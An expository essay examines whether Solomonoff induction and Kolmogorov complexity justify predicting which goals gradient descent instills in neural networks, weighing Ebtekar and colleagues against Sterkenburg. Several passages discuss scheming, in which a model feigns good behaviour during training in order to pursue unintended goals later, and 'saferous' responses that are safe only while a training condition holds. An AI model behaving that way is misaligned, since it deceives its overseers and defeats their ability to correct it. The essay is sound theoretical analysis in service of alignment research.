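# Whether Solomonoff induction supports simplicity arguments about trained neural networks

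## Solomonoff's prior, neural network training, and the argument that joins them

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the early 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and drops programs whose output conflicts with the data. No computer can fully carry out the method, but it has become a reference point in the theory of machine learning. Some writers on AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) have used its measure of simplicity to forecast what a neural network will learn in training, particularly which goals it will end up with.

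Such a forecast needs an argument that connects an ideal predictor to an actual training run. The argument is short, but it draws on two fields that use different terms.

### Programs and their lengths

In this theory, a program is a finite string of zeros and ones that a machine executes. A universal machine can simulate any other machine. If it is given a description of the other machine, followed by an input, it produces the output that the other machine would produce from that input. A laptop would be a universal machine if its memory were unlimited. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

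For a fixed universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of program p. The idea extends to functions with finitely many possible inputs, because one can write all of a function's outputs in a fixed order as one string. K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the function f, is therefore the same kind of quantity as the complexity of a string.

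A million-bit string that alternates 010101 to the end can be produced by the program "print 01 half a million times", which takes up a few hundred bits in most languages. For a string that records a million tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no shorter program than one that contains the whole record and prints it, and that program is slightly longer than the string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the arithmetic for the second case. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, so fewer than one string in 2^c can have a program more than c bits shorter than the string. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is fewer than one string in a million.

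No program can calculate K for every string. To prove this, Bédard assumes, for the sake of contradiction, that such a program exists. A second program could then use it to search through the strings, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds B bits, and print it. The second program consists of some fixed instructions plus the number B, which takes roughly 2 log B bits to write down, so for a large enough B the whole program is shorter than B bits. But then it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. We can still bound K from above. If a compressor shrinks a string to 5,000 bits, then K is at most 5,000 plus the length of the decompressor. This is why researchers who want to quantify the simplicity of a network's function use compressors as stand-ins.

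K also depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V (of the standard kind, which can imitate other machines at a fixed cost in program length) there is a constant c(U,V) such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c(U,V) for every string x.

The reason is that an interpreter for one language can be written in another. Putting a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of any Python program gives a LISP program with the same output. The interpreter's length does not depend on x. Bédard notes that this constant may be large but ceases to matter once the strings are long enough. The theorem applies to all strings once the two machines are fixed. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if the string is given first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the difference "can be literally anything". An argument that compares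 two particular goals in one particular network is in this second situation.

### From length to probability

Solomonoff's idea for turning lengths into probabilities was to feed the machine coin tosses in place of a program. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of length L is 2^(−L). The chance that the machine prints x is therefore the sum of these terms over every program that prints x:

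m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all p with U(p) = x.

This is the universal prior. It requires that no valid program be the beginning of another. Bédard shows that without this condition the sum is infinite, because a program that ignores whatever follows it would be counted again for each of its infinitely many continuations. The condition keeps the total probability of all strings to at most one.

If the shortest program for the alternating string has 300 bits, the prior gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−300). The record of coin tosses gets a probability near 2^(−1,000,000). The same preference for short programs shapes prediction, for which the theory uses machines that go on printing indefinitely. After a million alternating bits, a program that alternates forever still fits the data, and so do programs that alternate up to this point and then do something else. But a program that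 changes course generally has to specify where the pattern breaks, and each extra bit halves its weight. The method therefore gives a higher probability to the pattern continuing than to it breaking.

Many programs print the same string, and one might suspect that a great mass of long programs could outweigh a single short one. The coding theorem excludes this. In the form that *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives it, there are positive constants c₁ and c₂, dependent only on the machine, such that

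c₁ · 2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ · 2^(−K(x)).

The left half holds because the shortest program is itself one term of the sum. The right half is more surprising, since it means that all the longer programs together add no more than a constant factor. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains this as meaning that a string with many long descriptions also has a short one. Schmidhuber, whose *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) credits the theorem to Leonid Levin, adds that the match between probability and shortest description is slightly looser than a constant factor for machines that go on printing, which are the ones Solomonoff's predictions need.

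The theorem is about random programs on a universal machine. We would need separate evidence, including measurements, to know whether anything like it holds for random settings of a neural network's parameters.

### What recommends the prior

In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004), Grünwald and Vitányi call the universal distribution "a rigorous form of Occam's razor", after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. The mathematical case for using this distribution depends on a result about mixture predictors, which average the forecasts of a pool of predictors. Each predictor i starts with a weight w(i), and the weights then shift towards the predictors that have forecast well. The usual measure of error is log loss, which is −log of the probability a predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, so confident mistakes add the most loss. On any sequence,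 the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor i in the pool by at most −log w(i).

Sterkenburg's proof takes one line. The probability that the mixture assigns to a sequence is a sum of positive terms, one of which is w(i) times the probability that predictor i assigns to it, so the sum is at least as large as that term. A predictor with a starting weight of 2^(−100) can therefore beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence is and however the data arise.

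Solomonoff's version includes every program, with a weight of about 2^(−L) for a program of length L, so its loss exceeds any rival's by at most roughly the length of the rival's program. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) centres its defence of the universal prior on this guarantee. However, a bound of this kind holds for any positive weights that sum to at most one, not only for weights that favour short programs. The complete mixture is also not computable, so the guarantee applies to an ideal that no working system attains.

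### How a network comes to compute one function and not another

A neural network is a fixed recipe for combining an input with a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Large language models have billions of weights or more. Once the weights are set, the network computes one function from inputs to outputs.

Training usually begins from random weights. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on the training examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Its usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a new random batch of examples at each step. The procedure never measures the length of a program.

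The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Some functions occupy far more of the space of weights than others, so if the weights were drawn at random, some functions would come up often and others practically never. The network's prior over functions is the probability P(f) that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f.

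P(f) looks much like the universal prior. Both give the probability of an output when the instructions are drawn at random, where the instructions are weights for P(f) and programs for the universal prior. This similarity is much of why Solomonoff's theory appeals to people who study networks, though weights in a fixed architecture are not programs for a universal machine, and training is not a random draw.

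Data alone cannot tell a learner which of the functions that fit them is correct. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The observer learns that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the nineteen possible answers is given by the same number of them. Most people will guess that the function returns its input unchanged, so that 0 goes to 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), reduced to its remainder on division by 19, fits the data just as well and sends 0 to 9. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. Without such a bias, it would do no better than chance on inputs it has not seen.

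The same problem arises on a larger scale with a neural network, because its training examples don't determine what it will do on other inputs. To predict its behaviour on those inputs, one needs to know its inductive bias, and people who make simplicity arguments use the universal prior as a model of that bias.

### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The universal prior is the right starting point for prediction: before the data come in, hypotheses with shorter programs deserve more weight.
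2. Training yields functions with roughly the probabilities that the universal prior, updated on the training data, would give them. This is the bridge premise.
3. Of two outcomes that both fit the training data, outcome A has a shorter program than outcome B.
4. Training will therefore more probably yield A than B.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, uses the example of a model trained to collect gold coins. Suppose that every gold object in the training environment is a coin. A model with the goal "get gold" and a model with the goal "get gold coins" then behave identically and get the same score. The first goal seems to need a shorter program, since it leaves out the test for being a coin. By the four steps, training will more probably produce the model with the first goal, and its developers will discover this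 when it first encounters a gold object that isn't a coin, such as a ring. Writers on alignment have applied similar reasoning to a more serious outcome, scheming, in which a model performs well in training so that it can later pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

If the bridge premise held exactly, the odds of function A against function B, when both fit the data, would be 2^(K(B)−K(A)) to one, ignoring the constant factors in the coding theorem. A would be twice as likely as B if it were one bit simpler, and about a thousand times as likely if it were ten bits simpler. This exponential dependence gives the argument its force but also makes it fragile. Ten bits is far less than the length of an interpreter, so changing the universal machine could eliminate or reverse the difference.

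Few people state the bridge premise outright. Carlsmith finds a version of it in the work of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. As Carlsmith understands him, Hubinger imagines that SGD selects a model with probability proportionate to its simplicity. Carlsmith does not assume this. Ebtekar and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea that modern systems approximate universal induction, but they do not assert the premise either. They cite a proof that disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space correspond to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They leave open whether that tendency extends to all short programs and what it means for practical optimisation methods.

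If "simple" just means "probable", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, the bridge premise is true because training favours simple functions by definition. If a thousand townspeople are equally likely to be the murderer, "a man did it" is in this sense simpler than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it", just because it covers more of the suspects. But the third step can then no longer appeal to the length of a program. To show that A is simpler than B, one would first have to show that training is more likely to produce A, which is the conclusion. The argument is informative only if its measure of simplicity is independent of the probabilities it is supposed to explain.

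### Two jobs for simplicity

Philosophers and scientists usually discuss Occam's razor as a guide to what is true. According to it, the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence is more likely to be right, or is at least the better one to bet on. The four-step argument ends with a claim about what the training procedure produces, not about the world that the data describe. It concludes that gradient descent will more often arrive at the simpler of two functions that fit the training data.

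Neither claim implies the other. In the earlier example of the function on the numbers from 0 to 18, even if Occam's razor is perfectly sound and the true function returns its input unchanged, a procedure that picked at random among the 288 quintillion fitting functions would almost never return that one. Conversely, a procedure that tries programs in order of length, with a time limit on each, and returns the first that fits will produce simple results even in a world where the truth is always complicated. In both cases, we know what the procedure produces from how it selects a function.

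Occam's razor applies to the forecast, as it does to other predictions, but it applies to the hypothesis about the training process and not to the function that training produces. Carlsmith makes this distinction when he says that he is interested in the simplicity of the algorithm inside the selected model, not the simplicity of hypotheses such as "SGD selects a schemer". Suppose a lottery draws a hundred digits. A hundred ones has a much shorter program than a typical result, but Occam's razor gives no reason to bet on it, because the simplest account of the past draws is that all results are equally likely. Solomonoff induction, given a long enough record of the draws, would lead to the same conclusion.

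So even a strong case for the first step gives the conclusion no direct support, though it could help indirectly. Networks predict well on many tasks. If the regularities in those tasks are simple, as the first step suggests, then a learner that succeeds at them presumably favours simple functions of some sort. This inference is reasonable and may well be part of why people find the bridge premise plausible, but it doesn't establish which measure of simplicity applies or that the bias is exponential. It is weakest when applied to goals. Carlsmith observes that, some forms of moral realism aside, there are no "true goals" for a model to get right, so explaining the bias by the simplicity of real-world patterns does not easily extend to a model's goals.

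The argument therefore depends entirely on the second and third steps. On the first step, Ebtekar and colleagues defend the universal prior, while Sterkenburg denies that it offers much guidance to anyone who builds or studies real learners. Their dispute matters to the forecast mainly because of what each side says about the link to actual networks.

The bridge premise combines several questions that can be answered separately. One is whether randomly drawn weights favour simple functions, and by what measure. Another is whether that measure is close enough to Kolmogorov complexity for Solomonoff's theorems to apply. Even a yes to both would describe only P(f), and gradient descent might select quite different functions from those that random sampling would find. The third step requires comparing the simplicity of particular goals inside a network that already has many concepts, such as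 gold and coins, and finding a difference large enough to hold when simplicity is measured another way. Counting arguments reach a similar conclusion on different grounds, namely that training will probably produce one kind of model rather than another because more models of that kind fit the training data. These arguments don't require any one of those models to have a short program, but they still need a reason to think that training gives each model it could produce a comparable chance.

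## The view that trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction

One can defend the bridge premise by examining networks for signs of Solomonoff's prior, or by arguing from theory that any system that learns as broadly as modern AI must be close to Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues take the second approach. They argue that general-purpose models succeed on tasks nobody designed them for, that data alone cannot explain this, and that the only known explanation relies on a bias towards short programs. They are more cautious about actual systems and call their evidence preliminary.

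### Why data cannot supply the first bias

The argument begins with one of the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose a function maps each of n inputs to one of k outputs, and a learner has observed its value at m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each of the k possible outputs. In the earlier example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, n and k are 19 and m is 3, so 19^16 functions remain. Even after 18 observations, 19 functions remain, one for each possible output at the last input, so a learner who started by giving all functions equal probability still gives each of those outputs a probability of 1/19.

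Statisticians usually respond by restricting the learner to a small class of functions, because a member of a small class is unlikely to fit the data by luck. The functions of the form ax + b, reduced to remainders on division by 19, are such a class. It has 361 members, and only the function that returns its input fits the three observations. But the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, reduced the same way, also number 361, and only the cubic from the earlier example fits. The argument for small classes depends only on the number of members, so it doesn't favor the first class over the second, even though the second looks contrived. Preferring polynomials of low degree is not a safe rule either, because they fit some easily described functions very badly, such as rounding down to a multiple of ten.

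Ebtekar and colleagues use a second count to argue that experience with earlier problems cannot show which classes tend to work. They treat a series of learning problems as one function, whose input is a problem's position in the series and whose output is the entire function that solves it. The first count then applies unchanged. If the solutions are functions on the numbers from 0 to 18, the next one has about two septillion candidates, all equally compatible with the earlier solutions.

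Evolution also needs a starting bias to generalise. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those whose function gives the right output survive. If the first generation contains all functions in equal proportion, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. They do better only if the first generation was already biased towards the right sort of function, as it might be if simple molecular machinery produced that generation.

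The arithmetic is indisputable. Since neural networks beat chance on new inputs, it implies that they have some bias that does not come from their data. However, it does not show what that bias is. A preference for smooth functions, or for the functions that random weights produce most often, would be as consistent with the arithmetic as a preference for short programs.

### Simplicity relative to a vantage point

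To move from the claim that there is some bias to a claim about which bias it is, Ebtekar and colleagues first give up the idea that simplicity is absolute. Any probability distribution becomes a preference for short descriptions if an outcome of probability v gets a code of about log(1/v) bits. They also cite a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that even Solomonoff's prior can take an arbitrary shape over the strings of any given length.

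They replace simplicity with accessibility, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Most predictors that exist mathematically are ones nobody could build, such as one with next year's sports results written into its code. A good method may lose to those, but it should avoid losing by much to the predictors that somebody in the same position could build.

Accessibility depends on what one already has. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. A compressed file is shorter than the full text but works only with a decompression program. A one-line download command is shorter still, but it requires an internet connection. Someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They call all the information a learner has its information vantage point.

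In the formal version, the universal machine U has a second input tape, called an oracle, which holds this information as a string q. One can picture q as a snapshot of a computer's storage and the World Wide Web. Coin tosses again take the place of the program:

M^q(x) = the probability that U, with access to q, prints a string that starts with x.

Programs can now be short because they can look things up. A few lines of code might fetch a Python interpreter, some software packages and a dataset from q, and only those few lines count towards the length. The choice of programming language also matters less, since q can hold interpreters for every language in use. But the dependence on the machine remains. One could build a finite q into the description of another universal machine V, and M^q would then be ordinary Solomonoff induction on V, as they note in an appendix. The vantage point is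 therefore a reasoned way of choosing the machine.

### The regret bound

Their main result, Theorem 3, compares M^q with any rival predictor. If the rival runs on code p, and L is the total log loss on the data x, then

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

The left side is the regret, the number of bits by which M^q does worse than the rival. The constant c depends only on U. The remaining term is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data:

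MI^q(p : x) = log [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ],

where M^(p,q) has access to p as well as q. In other words, it is the number of bits M^q would save on x if someone added the rival's code to the oracle.

The proof starts with a machine that can look up p. The coin tosses have some fixed chance of producing the instruction to run it, so the probability that the rival gives to x is at most a constant times M^p(x). Adding q to the oracle lowers the machine's probability for x by at most another constant factor, because a program can ignore q. The rival's probability for x is therefore at most a constant times M^(p,q)(x). Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

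Suppose the data are a thousand tosses of a fair coin. A rival with these tosses in its code has zero loss, while M^q loses about 1,000 bits, and the mutual information is also about 1,000 bits. Another rival's code is just as long but contains a thousand tosses of a different coin. Having that code would not reduce M^q's loss, so this rival cannot beat M^q by more than the constant. The older bound is the same for both rivals, because the regret it permits is the length of the rival's program.

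A companion theorem shows that if a design procedure r bits long uses q and random numbers to write a predictor, the resulting code has on average at most about r bits of mutual information with the data. If all physical processes are computable, an engineer counts as such a procedure, so she cannot beat M^q by much unless she has relevant information that q lacks.

The bound concerns how well a predictor uses data and ignores computing time. It also holds only for log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If predictors are scored by the number of wrong guesses, M^q gets every guess wrong on some sequence, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally. M^q may also predict badly, since the theorem shows only that no accessible predictor does much better.

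All of this concerns a predictor that nobody can run. Whether a trained network resembles it is a separate question.

### The evidence from actual systems

Ebtekar and colleagues report no new experiments on that question. They collect other researchers' results, many from before 2025, which support different claims.

Some of Ebtekar and colleagues' arguments are about what networks can compute. Small feedforward networks can encode small logic circuits, recurrence and an external memory turn circuits into universal machines, and transformers that write out intermediate steps move towards universality. But being able to run every program is weak evidence that a network prefers short ones. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves reject a similar inference, noting that neural networks can approximate any function, but so can histograms, so this cannot be why networks generalise well. Among the works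 they cite for the computational argument is *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024), which treats the shortest program as a reasonable approximation of Solomonoff's whole sum over programs. The coding theorem supports that approximation only up to a constant factor.

Other results are about the preference for simplicity itself, including the proof about wide and narrow networks, measurements of simplicity bias, and Arthur Jacot's work relating the size of a network's weights to the size of a circuit. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether practical training methods keep the weights small in Jacot's sense.

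Proponents also cite *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues. Any predictor can be used as a compressor, because a string to which it gives probability P can be written in about −log P bits. Training a language model to reduce log loss therefore trains it to compress text. This makes the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity natural, but the link between prediction and compression holds for every predictor, including a table of letter frequencies. Any bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity must also count the length of the decompressor, which here includes the network's weights. The bridge premise requires the network's own function to have a short program, and good compression of the data does not establish that.

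Micah Goldblum and colleagues, in a 2024 position paper, attribute the success of machine learning to "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models". Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but they ask what the complexity is relative to, and argue that an argument from past success is open to their second objection. That objection is strong if the aim is to justify a bias without prior assumptions. It matters less to the bridge premise, which is an empirical claim about what training produces, so the past behavior of networks is the right kind of evidence for it.

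Finally, large language models can learn a new task from examples in their prompt. Several groups have argued that this resembles Bayesian inference, and Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argued in 2025 that it resembles Solomonoff induction in particular. But this evidence is about how the finished model adapts to its prompt while its weights stay fixed, and the bridge premise is about the training procedure that selects those weights.

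### Networks trained on random programs

The same distinction applies to the most direct experiment, in which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). With enough data and capacity, a network that minimises log loss on samples from a source learns to predict as well as anyone could knowing only how the source works. If the source is a universal machine that runs coin tosses as its program, the best possible predictor is Solomonoff's.

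Their machine used a programming language with only seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print at most 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers and LSTMs (an older design that processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward). Each network trained for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step.

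Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of them beat a benchmark based on shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data. This was not trivial, because the networks had no access to those programs. But the benchmark is only an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call it rather loose. The ideal predictor would beat it by an unknown margin, so we cannot tell from this result how close the networks came to the ideal.

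Another test used sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of the previous ones. An optimal predictor for these sources can be computed, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM both matched it after training on them. This is good evidence that networks can learn to average over many hypotheses in the right proportions, though the hypotheses here were far more limited than the set of all programs.

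Transformers trained on random programs also gained a little accuracy on fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained other transformers directly on those tasks, but these failed when tested on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Solomonoff's predictor has no such limit on length. The experiment is more than two years old and used short sequences, so it is a poor guide to the limits of current models.

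It is also limited as evidence about the bridge premise, because these networks learned to favour the output of short programs only because short programs had generated much of their training data. With different data they would have learned different preferences. Grau-Moya and colleagues leave the networks' own inductive bias out of their theory, since it matters less when data are unlimited. Ebtekar and colleagues add that data from a Solomonoff source do not determine how the networks behave on unseen inputs, so the networks must have contributed some bias of their own. They think researchers should now investigate how much bias an architecture has before training.

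Aditya Cowsik and colleagues (2026) develop the generator of random programs alongside the network. Peter Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a network to approximate a related principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Hutter co-wrote the experiment on random programs, the compression paper and the paper with Ebtekar, so these three are not independent sources.

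Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much of Solomonoff's guarantee holds for a network that only approximates the ideal mixture. Let η be the network's excess log loss in bits, averaged over data from that mixture. The network's excess prediction error, averaged over all data sources according to their prior weights, is at most about η. For a single source with prior weight w, however, the excess can be of order η/w, and they prove that no better bound is possible. For example, if η is 0.01 bits and the source has a 20-bit program, its weight is about one in a million. The excess error can then be of order 10,000, while the ideal mixture's total error is of order 20.

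Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose a predictor copies the ideal everywhere except after one very rare opening, where its predictions are random for a long time. Its average loss hardly changes. Changing the universal machine can also greatly loosen the bound on the average error, because it multiplies η by 4^c, where c is the constant in the invariance theorem. That factor is about 10^60 for a 100-bit interpreter. These are worst cases, and Li and Teng do not claim that networks typically behave this way. But forecasts about a model's goals often concern situations that are rare or absent in training, where a good average fit to the ideal guarantees the least.

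### The "cheap" version and its critics

None of this explains why ordinary gradient descent on ordinary data should favour short programs. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion from 2024 or earlier, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry debate an informal explanation that Lucius gave in a talk.

The argument starts with programs of a fixed length, such as 1,000 bits. If a hypothesis needs only 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs implement it. Only 2^800 programs implement a hypothesis that needs 200 bits. A program drawn uniformly at random is therefore 2^100 times more likely to implement the first hypothesis than the second, much as under Solomonoff's prior. Lucius suggests that a network's weights work similarly. A simple function would leave many weights free to vary and so fill an exponentially larger region of weight space, which would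 make fitting a large network to data by gradient descent a crude approximation of Solomonoff induction. He says the derivation involves "a lot of hand waving".

Kaarel objects that gradient descent is a local search, so a simple solution may be impossible to reach in small steps. His example is a parity problem. Each input is a row of bits, and the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. A short program can solve the problem by listing the positions, and ordinary linear algebra can recover them from examples. But a guess with most of the positions right typically does no better than chance, so a small improvement in the weights hardly lowers the error, and gradient descent gets almost no information about which way to adjust them.

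Dmitry argues more generally that what a network learns depends heavily on "findability", meaning that a path of small changes has to connect the solution to a typical starting point. He says the most efficient solution to parity is provably not learnable in this sense. A network that already had suitable concepts of language and logic could still solve parity, but its solution would be different and more elaborate.

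Lucius replies to Kaarel that small steps can add up to something less local over time, because a system's current state influences which problem it tries to fit next. He agrees with Dmitry about findability and calls his own slides a simplified toy story. This is a substantial concession, because the argument about volume describes a random draw of weights, and gradient descent has trouble learning parity even though a short program fits the data. We can't infer from this example how common such cases are in the training of large models.

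### What is accessible to a network

Under the relativised theory, simplicity depends on the information already available, so someone who predicts that a network will learn goal A rather than goal B because A is simpler has to say what information the network has during training. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that for an untrained network this information might include common computing primitives, and that for a pretrained one it might include the training data or the weights. In Carlsmith's example, "get gold" looks shorter than "get gold coins" in English, but a pretrained model that already represents gold coins as a single concept might need no more bits to specify them than to specify gold.

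How the predictor receives past data also matters. Suppose the data are a long run of zeros. If they are the start of the sequence being predicted, the ideal predictor becomes almost certain that the next symbol is a zero. If they are stored in the oracle and a new sequence begins, it must still give a one substantial probability, however long the run was. A forecast about a model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned could depend on whether one treats the pretraining data as part of the sequence or as part of the oracle.

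Unlike gradient descent, M^q also has unlimited time to search q, so anything a short program could eventually extract from q counts as accessible. In the parity problem, M^q can recover the hidden positions from the examples, but this is infeasible in practice for a network in training.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example from AI safety. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E holds throughout training but stops holding once the system is in use. Training a system on safe responses therefore also trains it on saferous ones. They hope to apply algorithmic information theory to such cases in future work. "Saferous" seems to need a longer program than "safe", but how much longer depends on how easily the network can already detect E.

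## The view that Solomonoff's theory tells us nothing about actual learners

Ebtekar and colleagues treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that real systems can resemble more or less closely. The philosopher Sterkenburg argues that this resemblance tells us nothing definite about a system, because every computable learner has it. Some writers on AI alignment reject the comparison because Solomonoff's prior covers programs of every length, whereas a network has a fixed number of weights throughout training. Answering one of these objections does not answer the other.

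### Why no usable method is universal

A universal predictor should learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no predictor can meet both requirements.

The proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence on which that predictor fails. Each bit of the sequence is one to which the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore has a log loss of at least one bit per step. But the sequence is computable, because the predictor is, so another computable predictor can generate the sequence and have no loss at all. The first predictor's regret against the second grows without limit.

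The proof doesn't apply to Solomonoff's method because the method isn't computable, though it can be approximated. A program can estimate the prior probability of a string by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print the string. This estimate never falls, and it converges to the true value. A prediction, however, is the probability of the string with the next bit added, divided by the probability of the string so far. While both estimates are still rising, their ratio can rise or fall. The ratio also converges to the right value, but nobody can tell how far off it is at any given point.

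Anyone who wants a forecast from Solomonoff's method has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence that it fails to predict. If the stopping points follow no computable rule, the method is still uncomputable. Some defenders might say that Solomonoff's definition at least comes close to being both universal and computable. Sterkenburg concludes instead that there can be no universal prediction method.

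### Dominance, not shortness

Even if we accept the ideal predictor as universal, simplicity may not explain its success. On data from any computable source, its predictions converge to the source's true probabilities, with probability one. Sterkenburg traces this to dominance, which means that for every predictor in the mixture, the prior gives each string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that predictor gives it. The one-line proof of the regret bound also uses dominance and does not use program length.

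The same family of priors has several equivalent descriptions, and only some of them refer to length. This is a reply to the objection that shortness matters because the fraction is larger for rivals with shorter programs. If the machine's input comes from tosses of a fair coin, a program of length L has probability 2^(−L). If the coin instead gives a one nine times out of ten, a program of a hundred ones has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, while a program of ten zeros, a tenth as long, has a probability of 1 in ten billion. A theorem that Sterkenburg helped to establish shows that, taken over all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same family of priors as the fair one.

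A limited form of Occam's razor still holds. The weights in a mixture sum to at most one, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1000 or more. Every hypothesis beyond some length must therefore have a smaller weight. But that length depends on the choice of weights, which can rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order. A forecast that training will produce goal A rather than goal B compares two hypotheses, so dominance gives it no support.

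### Approximations to the ideal

Solomonoff thought his theory could serve as a gold standard for induction systems, even though no system can attain it. A computer can approximate it by limiting how long each program may run, and the limit can rise as hardware improves. Sterkenburg accepts that these approximations converge to the ideal as the limit goes to infinity. But the predictor at every finite stage is computable and so lacks universal reliability, which was the theory's reason for valuing the ideal. The theory also gives no way to rank the finite approximations, which are the only versions anyone can run.

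It is also too easy for a method to count as an approximation. Any computable method qualifies under some choice of universal machine and limits. For example, we could design a machine that generates text from a table of letter frequencies whenever its program begins with a one, and acts as an ordinary universal machine only when its program begins with a million zeros. This machine is universal because it can imitate any other machine by adding a fixed prefix of about a million bits to each program. But an approximation limited to programs shorter than a million bits contains only the frequency table.

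By itself, then, the statement that modern networks approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't rule anything out. The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such an absurd machine. If we fix the machine in advance, for example by choosing a common programming language, the statement has content because it could turn out to be false. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine, but he says they would look "suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". They also can't be based on universal reliability, since it holds equally for all universal machines.

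This matters less to a forecaster, who needs to know which bias a network has but does not need to justify it.

Sterkenburg argues that every predictor favours short descriptions in some code, because any probability distribution can be turned into a code. This answers a defender who might add that Solomonoff's method, unlike a frequency table, weighs hypotheses by their simplicity. For example, a learner could start by giving probability one half to the contrived cubic from the earlier example and one in a million to the function that returns its input. In the code built from these probabilities, the cubic takes one bit and the other function takes about twenty. This learner also has a "simplicity bias" in its own code, so the phrase means nothing until someone specifies which code is being used.

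Without such a specification, the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg questions whether all the mathematics was needed to reach that advice.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's method often complain that it is not computable and that it depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders usually answer the first complaint by pointing to computable approximations. They answer the second by arguing that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, because all the ideal predictors converge to the true probabilities if the source is computable.

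Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that these two answers are incompatible. As Sterkenburg explains the argument, convergence depends on universal reliability, which the approximations lack. Two approximations based on different machines may therefore never converge, however much data they receive.

A trained network is computable, so the dilemma applies to anyone who describes it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. They cannot dismiss the choice of machine by saying that all choices agree in the long run, because even the ideal predictors converge only with probability one. For any two of them, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

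### Occam theorems without Solomonoff

There is another mathematical argument for Occam's razor that does not use Solomonoff's prior. Suppose a learner chooses from a list of N rules that someone fixed before seeing the data. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. The probability that a particular bad rule fits m random examples is at most (1−ε)^m, so the probability that any bad rule on the list fits them all is at most

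N(1−ε)^m.

There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits. If a bad program is one with an error rate above 10%, the probability that any bad program among them fits all of 200 examples is below one in a thousand. This bound depends on how many programs there are, not on their length, so it doesn't show that a short program that fits the data is probably accurate because it is short.

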